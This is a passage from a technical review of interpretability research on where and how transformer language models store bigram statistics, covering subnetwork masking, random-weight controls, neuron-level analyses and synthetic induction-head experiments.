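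So few weights cannot form a lookup table with an entry for each pair of tokens. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) counts about 130 million distinct bigrams in FineWeb-Edu-10B, a collection of web text, using GPT-2's vocabulary. About 33 million of them occur more than five times, or 24 for every weight in the Pythia 1B subnetwork. The subnetwork must therefore use regularities that many pairs share, information in the embedding tables, or both.

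The correlations also leave room for considerable error. Chang and Bergen trained the masks to match whole distributions, but they report correlations between surprisals, which take less compute and are easier to compare across models. They say that cross-entropies show similar patterns. A correlation of 0.959 leaves 8 per cent of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is 28 per cent of the surprisals' standard deviation, even after the best linear rescaling. If that standard deviation were 3 (an invented but plausible figure), the typical error would be 0.85, and the subnetwork's probability for the next token would typically be wrong by a factor of 2.3. In the four-token example at the start of this report, add-one smoothing and interpolation differed by at most a factor of 1.5. Correlations of this size therefore can't show which smoothing rule a subnetwork follows, if any.

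### The first feed-forward layer has the largest share

Chang and Bergen repeated the search at 16 checkpoints of Pythia 160M and Pythia 1B and at 21 checkpoints of the retrained GPT-2 Small. At every checkpoint, the first feed-forward layer contained more of the subnetwork than any other layer. In Pythia 1B this layer has only about 4 per cent of the maskable weights, so a random selection would not have favoured it. The result also fits Pythia's design, in which the first feed-forward layer receives only the current token.

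The subnetworks spread out as training continued. At the end of Pythia 1B's training, 17.9 per cent of the subnetwork was in attention layers and 82.1 per cent in feed-forward layers, compared with the 33 and 67 per cent that a random choice of parameters would give. Within the attention layers, the value and output matrices, which determine what information a head passes on, held 11.6 per cent of the subnetwork, and the query and key matrices, which determine which positions a head attends to, held 6.3 per cent.

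A bigram prediction can use attention because a head can attend to the current position as well as to earlier ones. There, it applies a fixed linear map to the current token's vector. This is compatible with both explanations that Chang and Bergen offer. The value and output matrices may store some bigram information, or they may help fit the subnetwork's activations to patterns in the full model.

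In Pythia 1B, the bigram subnetworks reached their best match at about step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model was closest to bigram predictions. After that, matching bigram predictions equally well required more weights. The correlation achievable with 500,000 weights, estimated from a curve fitted to several subnetworks at each checkpoint, fell from 0.949 to 0.919 by step 143,000. Chang and Bergen suggest that later training adapts some of the same weights to more refined predictions, which makes the bigram information harder to extract. The decline could also come from changes in the embedding tables rather than the feed-forward weights, because the tables are kept in every search but differ from one checkpoint to the next.

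Probing gives similar evidence that bigram information persists during training, but it points to later layers. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* trained linear probes, which are simple regressions from a model's internal vectors to a known quantity, at 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. The probes could still recover bigram log-probabilities long after the models' predictions had moved away from n-gram distributions. They did best at the third layer of Pythia 410M and the fourth of Pythia 1B, where they explained 84 and 82 per cent of the variance on held-out pairs.

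The two results are compatible because the probes predicted a different quantity, which was how likely the current token was given the previous one. A model needs attention to combine the two tokens, so Pythia's first feed-forward layer can't compute this quantity. Token frequency alone also accounted for some of the probes' success. When the probes predicted only the part of the log-probability that depends on the pairing, the explained variance fell to 64 and 63 per cent.

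A more serious problem with the location is that the first feed-forward layer also had the largest share at step 0, when every weight was still random. The search itself must therefore favour this layer to some extent. Chang and Bergen propose that early layers receive larger gradients, which affects model training and mask training in the same way. If so, ordinary training may well put bigram information in the first layer too, but the mask's location is poor evidence that it did, because the mask would have ended up there anyway.

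### The same search in untrained networks

Searching random networks also tests whether the subnetworks reflect anything the model learned. A mask over hundreds of millions of weights is very flexible, and choosing which weights to keep is a form of training. Chang and Bergen ran this control on three models, without a sparsity penalty. In one version, all the weights were random. In another, the embedding and unembedding tables were fully trained and only the layers between them were random. The table gives the correlations with bigram surprisals.

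| Network | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B | GPT-2 Small, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model with mask | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Random model with mask | 0.787 | 0.896 | 0.759 |
| Random layers and trained embeddings, with mask | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.974 |
| Trained embeddings, no layers | 0.305 | 0.628 | 0.680 |
| Trained embeddings joined by a linear map | 0.615 | 0.936 | 0.921 |

With trained embeddings, a mask over random layers does about as well as a mask over trained ones. The high correlations in the first row therefore don't show that the feed-forward weights learned bigrams. Chang and Bergen conclude that the trained embeddings explain much of the search's success in trained models.

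Without the layers, the product of the embedding and unembedding tables is a poor bigram model, unlike in the zero-layer transformer that Elhage and colleagues describe. When the mask deletes everything it can, the correlation drops to between 0.305 and 0.680. The model needs a transformation between the tables. In two of the three models, a single linear map works fairly well, although Chang and Bergen used the bigram subnetwork's output as the map's training target. In Pythia 160M, the linear map falls well short, so the subnetwork computes something that the map can't reproduce.

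In the retrained GPT-2 Small, the input and output embeddings alone, with no layers between them, have a correlation of 0.680 with the bigram surprisals. The full model, which is a working language model, has exactly the same correlation, so very different predictions can evidently correlate equally well with bigram surprisals.

The sparse subnetworks are better evidence than the random-layer control might suggest. Without a sparsity penalty, a mask can keep or drop each of Pythia 1B's 805 million maskable weights, a choice that takes 805 million bits to specify. Choosing which 1.38 million weights to keep takes only about 15 million bits, so a sparse mask has much less freedom to build a function that was not already there. The deciding comparison would apply an equally sparse mask to random layers with trained embeddings. Chang and Bergen report sparse masks for step 0, where the correlations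 were lower than later in training, but the embeddings were random there too. If the sparse mask failed on random layers but worked on trained ones, with trained embeddings in both cases, the difference would be due to the trained layers.

Other interpretability methods need the same kind of control. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vectors into simpler features, to trained transformers and to copies with random weights. Automatic scores for how well short descriptions fitted the features were similar for both. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses subnetwork probing, a closely related method that also trains a mask over a model's weights with a penalty on the number kept, and treats the result as a probe. A strong enough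 probe can learn the answer itself, and trained masks carry the same risk. Chang and Bergen acknowledge in a footnote that one might consider their own method too strong in this sense. They reply that the subnetworks also reproduce internal patterns of the full model and overlap with subnetworks trained for another purpose, and that removing them greatly damages the model.

### The turn from the current token to the next

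The main internal pattern is the residual stream's change from representing the current token to representing the next one. To measure this, Chang and Bergen recorded the vectors for 128,000 tokens after each layer. For each layer, they fitted one linear map from these vectors to the final vectors, just before the unembedding, and another back to the input embeddings. They then measured how much each map rotates the vectors.

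A two-dimensional rotation by an angle θ has the eigenvalues cos θ ± i sin θ, so its eigenvalues give the angle. A map that only stretches vectors has an angle of zero. In the residual stream, each map has hundreds or thousands of eigenvalues, and the study takes the median of their angles. A smaller median means that the layer's vectors need less rotation to line up with the target.

In GPT-2 Large, the median angle to the output fell from 70.5 degrees at the embeddings to 46.3 degrees after the first block, while the angle to the input rose from 0 to 56.2 degrees. The bigram subnetworks showed the same shift. It was clearest in Pythia 160M, where the angle to the output fell from 68.5 to 34.5 degrees, and weaker in Pythia 1B. Random subnetworks with the same number of weights in each matrix showed a much smaller shift.

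The comparison with random subnetworks is an easy test to pass, because a random 0.1 per cent of the weights leaves the vectors almost unchanged, whereas a subnetwork that predicts bigrams has to rotate them somewhere. If most of its useful weights are in the first block, most of the rotation will happen there. Its similarity to the full model is therefore partly a consequence of the weights' location. Chang and Bergen also found a similarity that the location doesn't imply when they compared the covariances of the vectors between every pair of layers. The subnetwork in Pythia 1B reproduced the break after the embeddings and many of the full model's later groups of similar layers.

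The jump in the full models is a finding about the models themselves, since it doesn't depend on any mask. But it concerns the whole first block, which in GPT-2 includes attention to earlier tokens, and moving closer to the output is not the same as predicting bigrams. Chang and Bergen say the rotation would fit the hypothesis that the models make bigram predictions at an intermediate stage, but they explicitly don't claim that this happens.

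The usual way to look for intermediate predictions is the logit lens, which applies the unembedding directly to an earlier layer's vectors. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) used it on three models, with sentences that people had been asked to complete. From the first layer on, the completions that most people chose typically had the highest probabilities, and the rarest completions had the lowest. In Pythia, the probabilities then rose gradually from layer to layer. These results are consistent with early layers moving towards the next token, but popular completions also tend to be common words, and the ranking doesn't distinguish between prediction of the next token and a preference for common words.

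Chang and Bergen regard the logit lens as unreliable in early layers because it misses information in a form that the unembedding can't yet use. The tuned lens first trains a linear map for each layer, so it can produce predictions that the model hasn't computed itself. The last row of the table above shows that a linear map can extract good bigram predictions from the input embeddings, before the model has computed anything.

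### Overlap and removal

For comparison, Chang and Bergen also trained masks to reproduce the full model's predictions instead of the bigram distribution, and called the results optimal subnetworks. When the penalty allowed only a few weights, these subnetworks behaved more like a bigram model than like the full model they were trained to imitate. Bigram prediction thus seems to be a good use of very few weights, even when the masks aren't trained for it.

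The two kinds of subnetwork also shared many individual weights. In Pythia 1B, 38.0 per cent of the bigram subnetwork was in the optimal subnetwork, 15.3 times as much as expected by chance. This was the highest ratio, and the lowest was 3.8, in Pythia 160M. The estimate of chance overlap keeps the number of weights in each matrix the same but selects them at random, so the overlap can't be explained by both subnetworks being concentrated in the first layer.

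This is fair evidence that the masks are not arbitrary, but it has weaknesses. Sparse optimal subnetworks predict roughly like bigram models, so measuring their overlap with bigram subnetworks largely compares the results of two searches for similar functions. Both searches might also tend to select certain kinds of weights, such as large ones, and the estimate of chance overlap does not account for that. The overlap is also far from complete. In the original GPT-2 Small, the optimal subnetwork contained only 14.3 per cent of the bigram subnetwork. Chang and Bergen accept that other sets of weights may produce the same predictions.

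Removing the bigram subnetwork from the full model drastically increased the loss on 1.2 million tokens of unseen text, about as much as removing a slightly larger optimal subnetwork, and sometimes more. Removing a random subnetwork of the same size, with the same distribution over the matrices, had almost no effect. Given the start of a sentence, GPT-2 Large produced only line breaks without its bigram subnetwork, but without a random subnetwork it continued fluently about the right to be forgotten.

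These experiments, with their large contrast between the bigram and random subnetworks, show that the model depends on the weights, but not that it depends on them for bigram prediction. Chang and Bergen write in their appendix that removing a circuit should ideally subtract its function and leave the rest of the model's behaviour intact. A model without its bigram predictions should then still be able to use the wider context, for instance to repeat a name from earlier in the text. The endless line breaks suggest that something more basic has failed. The later layers may no longer receive a usable representation of the current token, as one would expect if the first feed-forward layer supplies the effective embedding that *Copy Suppression* describes in GPT-2 Small. Chang and Bergen accordingly conclude that the subnetworks are sufficient for bigram predictions and necessary for reasonable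 next-token predictions.

A model can also depend on weights for reasons that have little to do with any particular prediction. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms that two OLMo models depend critically on "super weights", a few weights at specific positions in the feed-forward layers. Zeroing the largest weights of the same type in five other models had no measurable effect. The paper attributes the difference to unusually large activations, whose pattern varies between model families. A more demanding control for bigram subnetworks would remove the same number of weights, choosing ones that are equally active on ordinary text but contribute little to bigram prediction.

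### Stricter tests of a subnetwork

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set a higher standard for claims about what a group of weights does. They split each weight matrix of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into a sum of simple matrices, trained so that only a few matter for any given input. Those few must be sufficient on their own and remain sufficient when any combination of the others is present, wholly or in part. Checking every combination is impossible, so they search adversarially for the one that does the most damage.

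The bigram subnetworks have passed the test for only one such combination, in which every other maskable weight is zero. The full model never operates in this setting. If restoring some of the other weights scrambled the bigram predictions, the subnetwork would not be a separable part of the model, however well it worked alone. The stricter test would need some adaptation, because the full model's predictions use much more than the current token, and restoring enough weights should move the output away from the bigram distribution. The adapted test would have to distinguish this useful change from interference.

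To test whether the rest of the model builds on the bigram subnetwork, Chang and Bergen suggest adding other known circuits to the subnetworks they have released, one at a time. For example, adding an attention circuit that copies names from earlier in the text should raise the probability of those names and leave the other bigram predictions mostly unchanged. If such additions worked, the subnetwork would be the model's foundation. If they disrupted the bigram predictions, the mask would more likely have built a bigram model from weights that normally do something else.

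## What early feed-forward neurons detect and what they write

Researchers can examine neurons one at a time to find out what the weights of an early feed-forward layer normally do. A neuron that predicts from an n-gram must fire on that n-gram, and the vector it adds to the residual stream must favour the tokens that usually follow. A neuron can fire on an n-gram without favouring those tokens, since it may serve another purpose, such as giving later layers information about the phrase's meaning.

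Most work on this question uses a description of the layer from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They call the vector that determines when neuron i fires its key, kᵢ, and the vector it adds to the residual stream its value, vᵢ. With g for the non-linear function, as before, the layer becomes:

FF(x) = Σᵢ g(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

The terms "key" and "value" come from neural memory networks, an earlier design in which the coefficients on the values add up to one. Transformer MLP layers don't have this constraint, so any number of neurons can fire at once. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes bias terms in the formula. One of them is a vector that the layer adds at every position, regardless of the input. This vector could raise the logits of common tokens everywhere, as a unigram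 model would.

It helps to see what a layer would look like if it both detected and predicted perfectly. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) gives a formula for one, taken from work by Bietti and colleagues, who replaced the feed-forward layer with a single matrix:

W_F = Σ_v Σ_u log P(u | v) · w_U(u) w_E(v)ᵀ

Here w_E(v) is the embedding of the current token v, w_U(u) is the unembedding vector of a candidate next token u, and P(u | v) is the bigram probability. Suppose all these vectors have length one and different tokens' vectors are nearly orthogonal. Multiplying W_F by w_E(v) then nearly removes the terms for other current tokens and leaves the sum of the vectors w_U(u), each weighted by log P(u | v). The unembedding turns this sum into a logit close to log P(u | v) for each u. In this layer the embeddings act as keys and the weighted sums as values. A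 trained layer isn't guaranteed to work this way, so researchers have to check its keys and values separately.

### What makes early neurons fire

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. They randomly chose ten of the 4,096 neurons in each layer and retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25, and found at least one for every neuron. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly surface-level, often a shared last word. One neuron in the first layer fired most strongly on text ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards the examples more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

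They also deleted single tokens from the texts that most strongly activated each of 1,600 neurons. Deleting a token at the end affected the neurons more than deleting one at the beginning, and deleting the last token had less effect in the upper layers than in the lower ones. N-gram detectors should behave this way, but so should any neuron in a layer that still mainly represents the current token.

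Neurons look more selective than they are when judged only by the examples that activate them most strongly. Between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's neurons were active on a typical piece of text, so the average neuron fires at 10 to 50 per cent of positions. A neuron whose top examples nearly all end in "press" may also respond, more weakly, to thousands of other words.

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) used a much stricter definition in *Neurons in Large Language Models*. They examined Meta's OPT models, which have 125 million to 66 billion parameters. The non-linear function in these models sets negative inputs to zero, so a neuron is either on or off. They called a neuron a token detector if a group of one to five tokens accounted for at least 95 per cent of its activations and it fired at least 95 per cent of the time when one of those tokens was present. Earlier context can hardly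 affect whether such a neuron fires.

The largest model has 5,351 token detectors. The lower half of its 64 layers contains about 1.2 million neurons, so even if all the detectors are in those layers, they make up less than half a per cent of the neurons there. Together the detectors cover more than 10,000 tokens, roughly a fifth of the vocabulary. No layer covers more than about 1,500 tokens, and each layer mostly covers tokens that the layers below it do not. If these neurons hold a bigram table, it is spread across many layers.

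The number of token detectors in the early layers also depends on model size. OPT models with 13 billion parameters or more have many from the first layer on, while in smaller ones the number rises over the early layers before it falls. Chang and Bergen found their bigram subnetworks in models with about a billion parameters or fewer. If these models resemble the smaller OPT models, their first layer has few dedicated detectors, and most of its bigram information would have to come from combinations of less selective neurons.

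Voita and colleagues also found trigram detectors, using a looser limit of 50 trigrams per neuron. Larger models also have more of these detectors, and the number of trigrams the detectors cover jumps at 30 billion parameters.

Many early neurons don't detect tokens or n-grams. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70 per cent are dead, meaning that they never fired on 20 million tokens of varied text. Others respond only to position. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons fire in alternating ranges of positions and together cover the whole length of the text. Voita and colleagues point out that these positional neurons do not fit the key-value description, because their keys match no text pattern and their values don't seem to favour any sensible set of tokens. The 350-million-parameter model has no dead neurons, and its neurons lack the selectivity for particular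 tokens found in the other models. It normalises its vectors after each layer instead of before, so even a small design choice can affect whether neurons specialise in detecting particular tokens.

### What early neurons add to the prediction

To find the token each neuron favours most, Geva and colleagues multiplied the neuron's value vector by the unembedding and took the highest-scoring token. They compared it with the next token in the training example that activated the neuron most strongly. The two matched for almost no neurons in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the match rate rose quickly, to a maximum of 3.5 per cent. A random guess from the vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens would match 0.0004 per cent of the time.

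This result counts against early prediction, but the test is hard to pass because it compares a whole distribution with one observed token. In the four-token example at the start of this report, a neuron that fired only on h and stored the raw proportions perfectly would rank a first, but a followed h only six times out of ten. After a word like "the", even the best single guess is usually wrong. A perfect bigram neuron would therefore often fail, so the 3.5 per cent in the upper layers is a better result than it sounds. A rate "close to zero" could also include some real predictors. A rate of 0.1 per cent would fit that description and still be 250 times the rate expected by chance, with about four such neurons in each layer.

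Another limitation is that the test examines neurons one at a time, whereas the layer adds up hundreds of values. In every layer, the top token of the layer's output matched none of its neurons' top tokens in at least 68 per cent of cases. Some of the exceptions look like stored n-grams. When at least one neuron matched the layer, that token was a common function word 60 per cent of the time, and the preceding text was shorter than five tokens 43 per cent of the time. Geva and colleagues suggest that individual neurons may store very common patterns and that everything else requires a combination of neurons. The low match rate in layers 1 to 10 is therefore good evidence that few early neurons individually hold a readable prediction, but much weaker evidence about the layer as a whole.

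The token detectors in OPT seem more promising. Voita and colleagues show several examples from the largest model, including these three:

| Layer | Fires on | Tokens raised most | Tokens lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "title", "titles" | "holder", "holders", "Shot", "sponsor" | "title", "titles" |
| 5 | "weather" | "patterns", "conditions", "pattern", "condition" | "weather", "bart", "antry" |
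| 10 | "school", "schools", "schooling" | "girl", "boy", "House", "district" | "school", "schools" |

"Title holder", "weather patterns" and "school district" are the sort of pairs a bigram table contains, but they are only examples. Voita and colleagues neither report how many detectors raise likely continuations nor compare the scores with corpus counts.

"Neurons in Large Language Models: Dead, N-gram, Positional" reports that more than 80 per cent of detectors in OPT suppress their own trigger token, and interprets this as the model deliberately removing information about the current token. A simpler explanation is that OPT, like GPT-2, has tied embeddings, so suppressing "title" after "title" may just correct the direct path's tendency to repeat the current token. With tied embeddings, a projection onto the vocabulary can't distinguish the two explanations. Repeating the measurement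 in Pythia, which has separate input and output embeddings, would help.

The groups of triggers are also relevant to smoothing. Most detectors cover variants of one word, such as its plural and its capitalised form, and add the same vector for all of them, scaled by how strongly they fire. Acting alone, such a neuron can't learn that "holder" is more likely after "title" than after "titles". It pools evidence from related histories, as a class-based n-gram model does when it replaces each word with a category. This would improve predictions after rare variants and worsen them where the variants have different continuations, unless other neurons compensate. None of the smoothing rules described earlier pools histories in this way.

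### Feed-forward outputs in a small character model

Researchers can test a whole layer's output without working out what any single neuron does. In the unreviewed blog post *Beyond Self-Attention*, Pather (2024) tried this on a six-block, character-level transformer with about 10.8 million parameters, trained on 40,000 lines of Shakespeare. He hypothesized that a feed-forward layer gives similar outputs for strings that have similar continuations, so that one could recover the model's prediction by finding strings with similar outputs and counting what followed them.

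One experiment used 20,000 ten-character prompts from the training text. For each prompt and each block, it identified every ten-character string in the training text whose feed-forward output pointed in nearly the same direction as the prompt's. For the prompt "And only l", the first block gave 94 strings, all ending in "y l". The next character after these strings was "i" 38.9 per cent of the time, followed in frequency by "o", "a" and "e". The full model gave "i" a probability of 43.7 per cent and ranked the other three in nearly the same order. In this case, the first block's output seems to group strings by their last three characters, as a character four-gram model would.

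It was a well-chosen example. For "hing tremb", the first block's strings were followed most often by "e", whereas the model was almost certain of "l" (as in "trembling"). To handle such cases, Pather combined the counts from all six blocks, with weights that he tuned by hand. He measured the match with the Hellinger distance:

H(P, Q) = √(½ Σ (√p − √q)²)

The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. It averaged 0.17 over all prompts. Three copies of the model, retrained from different random starting weights, were on average 0.11 from the original. For comparison, the add-one and interpolated columns in the four-token example are 0.056 apart.

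The average is less impressive than it seems because every prompt came from the training text. Each prompt therefore matched itself perfectly in every block, and the character that actually followed it was always among the counts. The model had also partly memorised this text, with an average surprisal of 0.93 on training text and 1.51 on held-out text. Prompts from the held-out text would have been a fairer test.

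The combined result hardly uses the early layers, so the average of 0.17 is evidence about the fourth and fifth blocks. Pather's weights were 0.01 for the first two blocks, 0.1 for the third, 1.5 for the fourth, 6 for the fifth and 0.01 for the last. These weights multiply raw counts, so a block that finds more strings also contributes more. For "And only l", the first block contributes less than 0.1 per cent of the total if all the strings are about equally common.

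A separate test does give evidence about the first block. Pather learned, for each of the 65 characters, a direction in the residual stream that makes the final part of the model predict that character. He then checked whether each feed-forward output pointed towards the characters predicted from its similar strings. A prompt passed if all the characters making up 90 per cent of that prediction ranked in the top half of the 65. The table compares the pass rate with a simulated chance rate. The last column gives the average Hellinger distance between the model's normal predictions and its predictions without the block's feed-forward output.

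| Block | Prompts that passed | Expected by chance | Distance without the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 16% | 0.70 |
| 2 | 52% | 17% | 0.19 |
| 3 | 57% | 18% | 0.15 |
| 4 | 58% | 18% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 68% | 21% | 0.14 |
| 6 | 82% | 21% | 0.17 |

Even the first block's output points towards likely continuations three times as often as chance would suggest. It uses directions learned at the end of the model, so some of its prediction is readable without translation. However, counting the top half of the alphabet as likely makes this a lenient test, and Pather says the figures are not "a ringing endorsement". A character model is also an easy case, since a layer with 1,536 neurons has more than enough to give each of 65 characters its own. The 0.70 in the last column shows that the model depends heavily on the first feed-forward layer, but as with GPT-2, removing that layer may simply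 leave later layers unable to recognise the current token.

### Assembling words from tokens

On a rival account, early layers mainly work out what the current word is. Tokenisers split less common words into pieces that mean little on their own. Llama 2's tokeniser, for example, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". The model has to combine these pieces before it can use the word, and a neuron that fires on "he" followed by "astern" would help it do so. That neuron would detect an n-gram without predicting anything about the next token.

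Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested how the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 recognises words split into several tokens. They took words that are normally a single token, such as "eating", and fed them to the model in two pieces, "eat" and "ing". By the middle layers, the vector at "ing" was usually closer to the input embedding of "eating" than to that of any other token. They then removed the feed-forward outputs that most resembled the whole word, which occurred in about 5 per cent of layers. The share of words they could recover fell from 85 to 18 per cent. Removing the same number of outputs at random made little difference.

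Part of that fall comes from the method itself, because subtracting vectors that point towards "eating" from a sum makes the sum point less towards "eating". A follow-up with country names avoids this problem by measuring whether the model can still name the capital. With the country's name split in two, the model answered correctly 88 per cent of the time. Removing outputs at random reduced this to 74 per cent, and removing the outputs that resembled the country's name reduced it to 41 per cent. So the model uses these outputs to identify the word.

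In layers 1 and 2, the last piece of a word attends unusually strongly to the earlier pieces. Feed-forward layers begin to supply the whole word only around layers 3 and 4. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about the first feed-forward layer, where Chang and Bergen found most of their bigram parameters.

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) studied the same process in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* by measuring what information the model loses. They trained linear probes on each layer of Llama 2 and Llama 3 to recover the current token and its neighbours. The probes' accuracy for the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers at the last token of a multi-token word or name, but not at other tokens. Feucht and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the model has replaced the separate pieces with a representation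 of the whole word or name.

The effect appeared across some 80,000 words from Wikipedia, but it is unreliable for individual words. A search for multi-token words based on this effect found fewer than 2 per cent of them in Llama 2 and about 0.1 per cent in Llama 3. The probes also read the whole residual stream, so they don't show whether attention or feed-forward layers cause the drop in accuracy. A linear probe may also fail when the information is still present in a different form.

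Voita and colleagues describe detectors that suppress ordinary single tokens such as "title", whereas Feucht and colleagues find that such tokens stay recoverable. They studied different models, but the two results may be compatible even within one model. Subtracting one direction from the residual stream lowers the logit of "title", but a probe can still recover the token from everything else that the layers have added.

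Gurnee and colleagues, cited by Feucht and colleagues, found neurons in Pythia that respond to several unrelated phrases, including "apple developer" and the two tokens of "Bloomington". Such a neuron writes in the same direction for both phrases, so it can't favour the right continuation of each. Other neurons have to resolve the ambiguity, whether the layer is identifying the phrase or predicting what follows it. This is another reason to expect little from interpreting the value vectors of early neurons one by one.

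### Reading early layers through the unembedding

All the direct evidence about what early neurons predict depends on how their outputs are translated into tokens. Geva and colleagues multiplied early value vectors by the unembedding matrix, and they say this assumes that all layers use the same space. They suggest that the lower layers may not, in which case the method can give the wrong token. For example, suppose the unembedding vector of token a is (1, 0), that of token b is (0, 1), and an early neuron adds (0, 1). By this method, the neuron predicts b. But if a later layer always responds to (0, 1) by adding (2, −1), the final vector is (2, 0) and the model predicts a.

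The direct reading, which multiplies an early value by the unembedding, still gives the value's exact direct contribution to the logits, apart from the normalisation step. A near-zero match rate in layers 1 to 10 means that these direct contributions seldom favour the observed next token. The match rate doesn't measure what the value contributes through later layers. Chang and Bergen's rotation measurements suggest that this indirect contribution could be large, since the first block leaves the residual stream well short of its final orientation.

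But the spaces can't be entirely different. When Geva and colleagues read the residual stream in the bottom few layers of their model, the top-scoring token was already the model's final choice about a third of the time. Some of these matches will be common words that need little context, and the residual stream also includes the embedding and whatever attention has added. Still, the matches would be much rarer if early layers used an unrelated space.

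"Stored in another basis" can also mean two things. Later layers might apply one fixed linear map to everything the early layer adds, in which case the early layer already contains the continuations and the map only changes their coordinates. Or later layers might use the early output as a label for the current token and look up the continuations themselves. To distinguish these cases, one could fit a single linear map from the layer's output to bigram log-probabilities on half the vocabulary and test it on the other half. The baseline would have to be a map fitted the same way to the input embeddings, because Chang and Bergen found that a linear map between trained embedding tables can already give good bigram predictions. Only the improvement over that baseline could be attributed to the layer.

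Word assembly and bigram prediction can both occur in early layers, even in the same vector. Kaplan and colleagues measure which token a vector most resembles, so a vector can count as "eating" and still have a smaller component that favours "out" or "habits" as the next word. Both processes need n-gram detectors. Engram, a system of n-gram lookup tables added to early layers, could support either process, because the vector it retrieves for an n-gram need not be a prediction.

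Pythia's first feed-forward layer receives only the current token, so it cannot assemble words from several pieces, although it could enrich the representation of a single-token word. In GPT-2, OPT and Llama, the first feed-forward layer comes after attention, so it could help both to assemble words and to predict the next token. One could test a detector neuron in these models by removing only the part of its value vector that raises the scores of likely next tokens. If the model then did worse at predicting common pairs but could still identify the word, the neuron would have been doing both.

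## Why training stores bigram statistics in feed-forward weights

The studies so far looked for bigram information in trained networks and their checkpoints. Fewer studies have examined why training would store it in feed-forward weights. These use artificial tasks, so the researchers know which predictions depend on corpus statistics and which depend on the context. Their main explanation is that a feed-forward layer receives a strong signal from the current token, so gradient descent can start learning bigrams there from the first step, when attention still only averages over the whole text. This argument applies equally to all feed-forward layers, including the first.

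### Bigrams that change from text to text

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, designed the task that later work builds on. They generated sequences from the character bigram frequencies of a small Shakespeare corpus with 65 distinct characters, except after a few trigger characters. Within a sequence, the same character always followed a given trigger, but that character was chosen at random for each new sequence. A model can predict most characters from global bigram statistics, but after a trigger it has to look back at what followed that trigger earlier.

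Transformers can do this with an induction head, which needs two attention layers. A head in the first layer copies each token to the position after it. A head in the second layer can then find a position whose preceding token matches the current one, and copy the token at that position. When the triggers were the same in all sequences, a two-layer transformer got over 99 per cent of these predictions right, compared with about 55 per cent for a one-layer model.

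To see which weights learned what, Bietti and colleagues simplified the two-layer model. They froze the embeddings, the unembedding and several attention matrices at random values, and put a single linear feed-forward layer, W_F, after the second attention layer. They passed each token's embedding through only W_F and the unembedding, and measured the KL divergence between the resulting prediction and the true bigram distribution. The divergence fell quickly, before the induction head had fully formed. Later it rose slightly, perhaps because W_F, which also receives the induction head's output, had begun to use it.

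W_F therefore learned something close to a bigram table that works on its own. The model learned these bigrams early in training, but it stored them in W_F, its last layer.

*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* builds a non-linear version of this layer by hand, with one neuron for each token in the vocabulary. It smooths crudely, giving unseen pairs a small probability ε instead of zero, because no context could overcome a logit of minus infinity. The size of ε matters because the layer's logits are added to those from attention. With ε = 0.001, the logit of an unseen continuation is 4.6 below that of a continuation with probability 0.1, and the induction head has to make up this difference before the model can favour a new pairing it has just read.

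### A generic token that competes with the context

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, tested the two kinds of prediction at positions where they conflict. For example, after "John gave a book to" in a text that also mentions Mary, the bigram "to the" makes "the" a likely next word, while the context makes "Mary" likely.

Their artificial version uses the same 65 characters plus one extra token, the noise token. It has a single trigger, and for each sequence they choose a correct token at random. The noise token follows each occurrence of the trigger with probability α, and the correct token follows with probability 1 − α. In the main experiment, α was 0.5. If the trigger were "e" and the noise token "#", one sequence might contain "ek" and "e#" about equally often, and the next "em" and "e#". Each sequence has 256 tokens and ends with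 the trigger, and the model must predict the next token. The best prediction gives half the probability to the noise token, which is the same in every sequence, and half to the correct token, which the model can find only in the context.

The model used 256-dimensional vectors and had two blocks, each with an attention layer and a non-linear feed-forward layer. Its embeddings and unembedding stayed at their random starting values. Within about five training steps, the model gave the noise token nearly all the probability. That probability fell to about half as the induction head developed. When Chen and colleagues removed the second feed-forward layer from the trained model and tested it on sequences without noise, the probability of the correct token rose to about 0.98.

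This ablation removed one prediction and left the other intact, so it is much cleaner than removing bigram subnetworks from GPT-2 or Pythia, which left the models barely able to predict anything. The attention patterns are consistent with this result. The second attention layer attended to places where the correct token followed the trigger and put little attention on places where the noise token did. A model first trained without noise attended to every token that followed a trigger, then stopped attending to the noise tokens when training continued on noisy sequences.

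Whether the layer learned a bigram is less clear. The training loss covers only the last position, where the current token is always the trigger, so a layer that raised the noise token's logit after every token would do just as well. This seems to be roughly what happened. When Chen and colleagues passed each token's embedding through the layer, the noise token received a large logit every time. The layer had learned that the noise token is common, which a unigram model could also express.

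Another of their experiments used the full table of character bigrams and varied the split of parameters between attention and feed-forward layers. With the total number of parameters fixed, models with fewer feed-forward parameters had a higher loss on the bigram predictions. The models were trained for only 100 steps, so this shows that feed-forward layers help a model learn bigrams quickly, but it doesn't rule out that attention could learn them with more training.

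### The first gradient step

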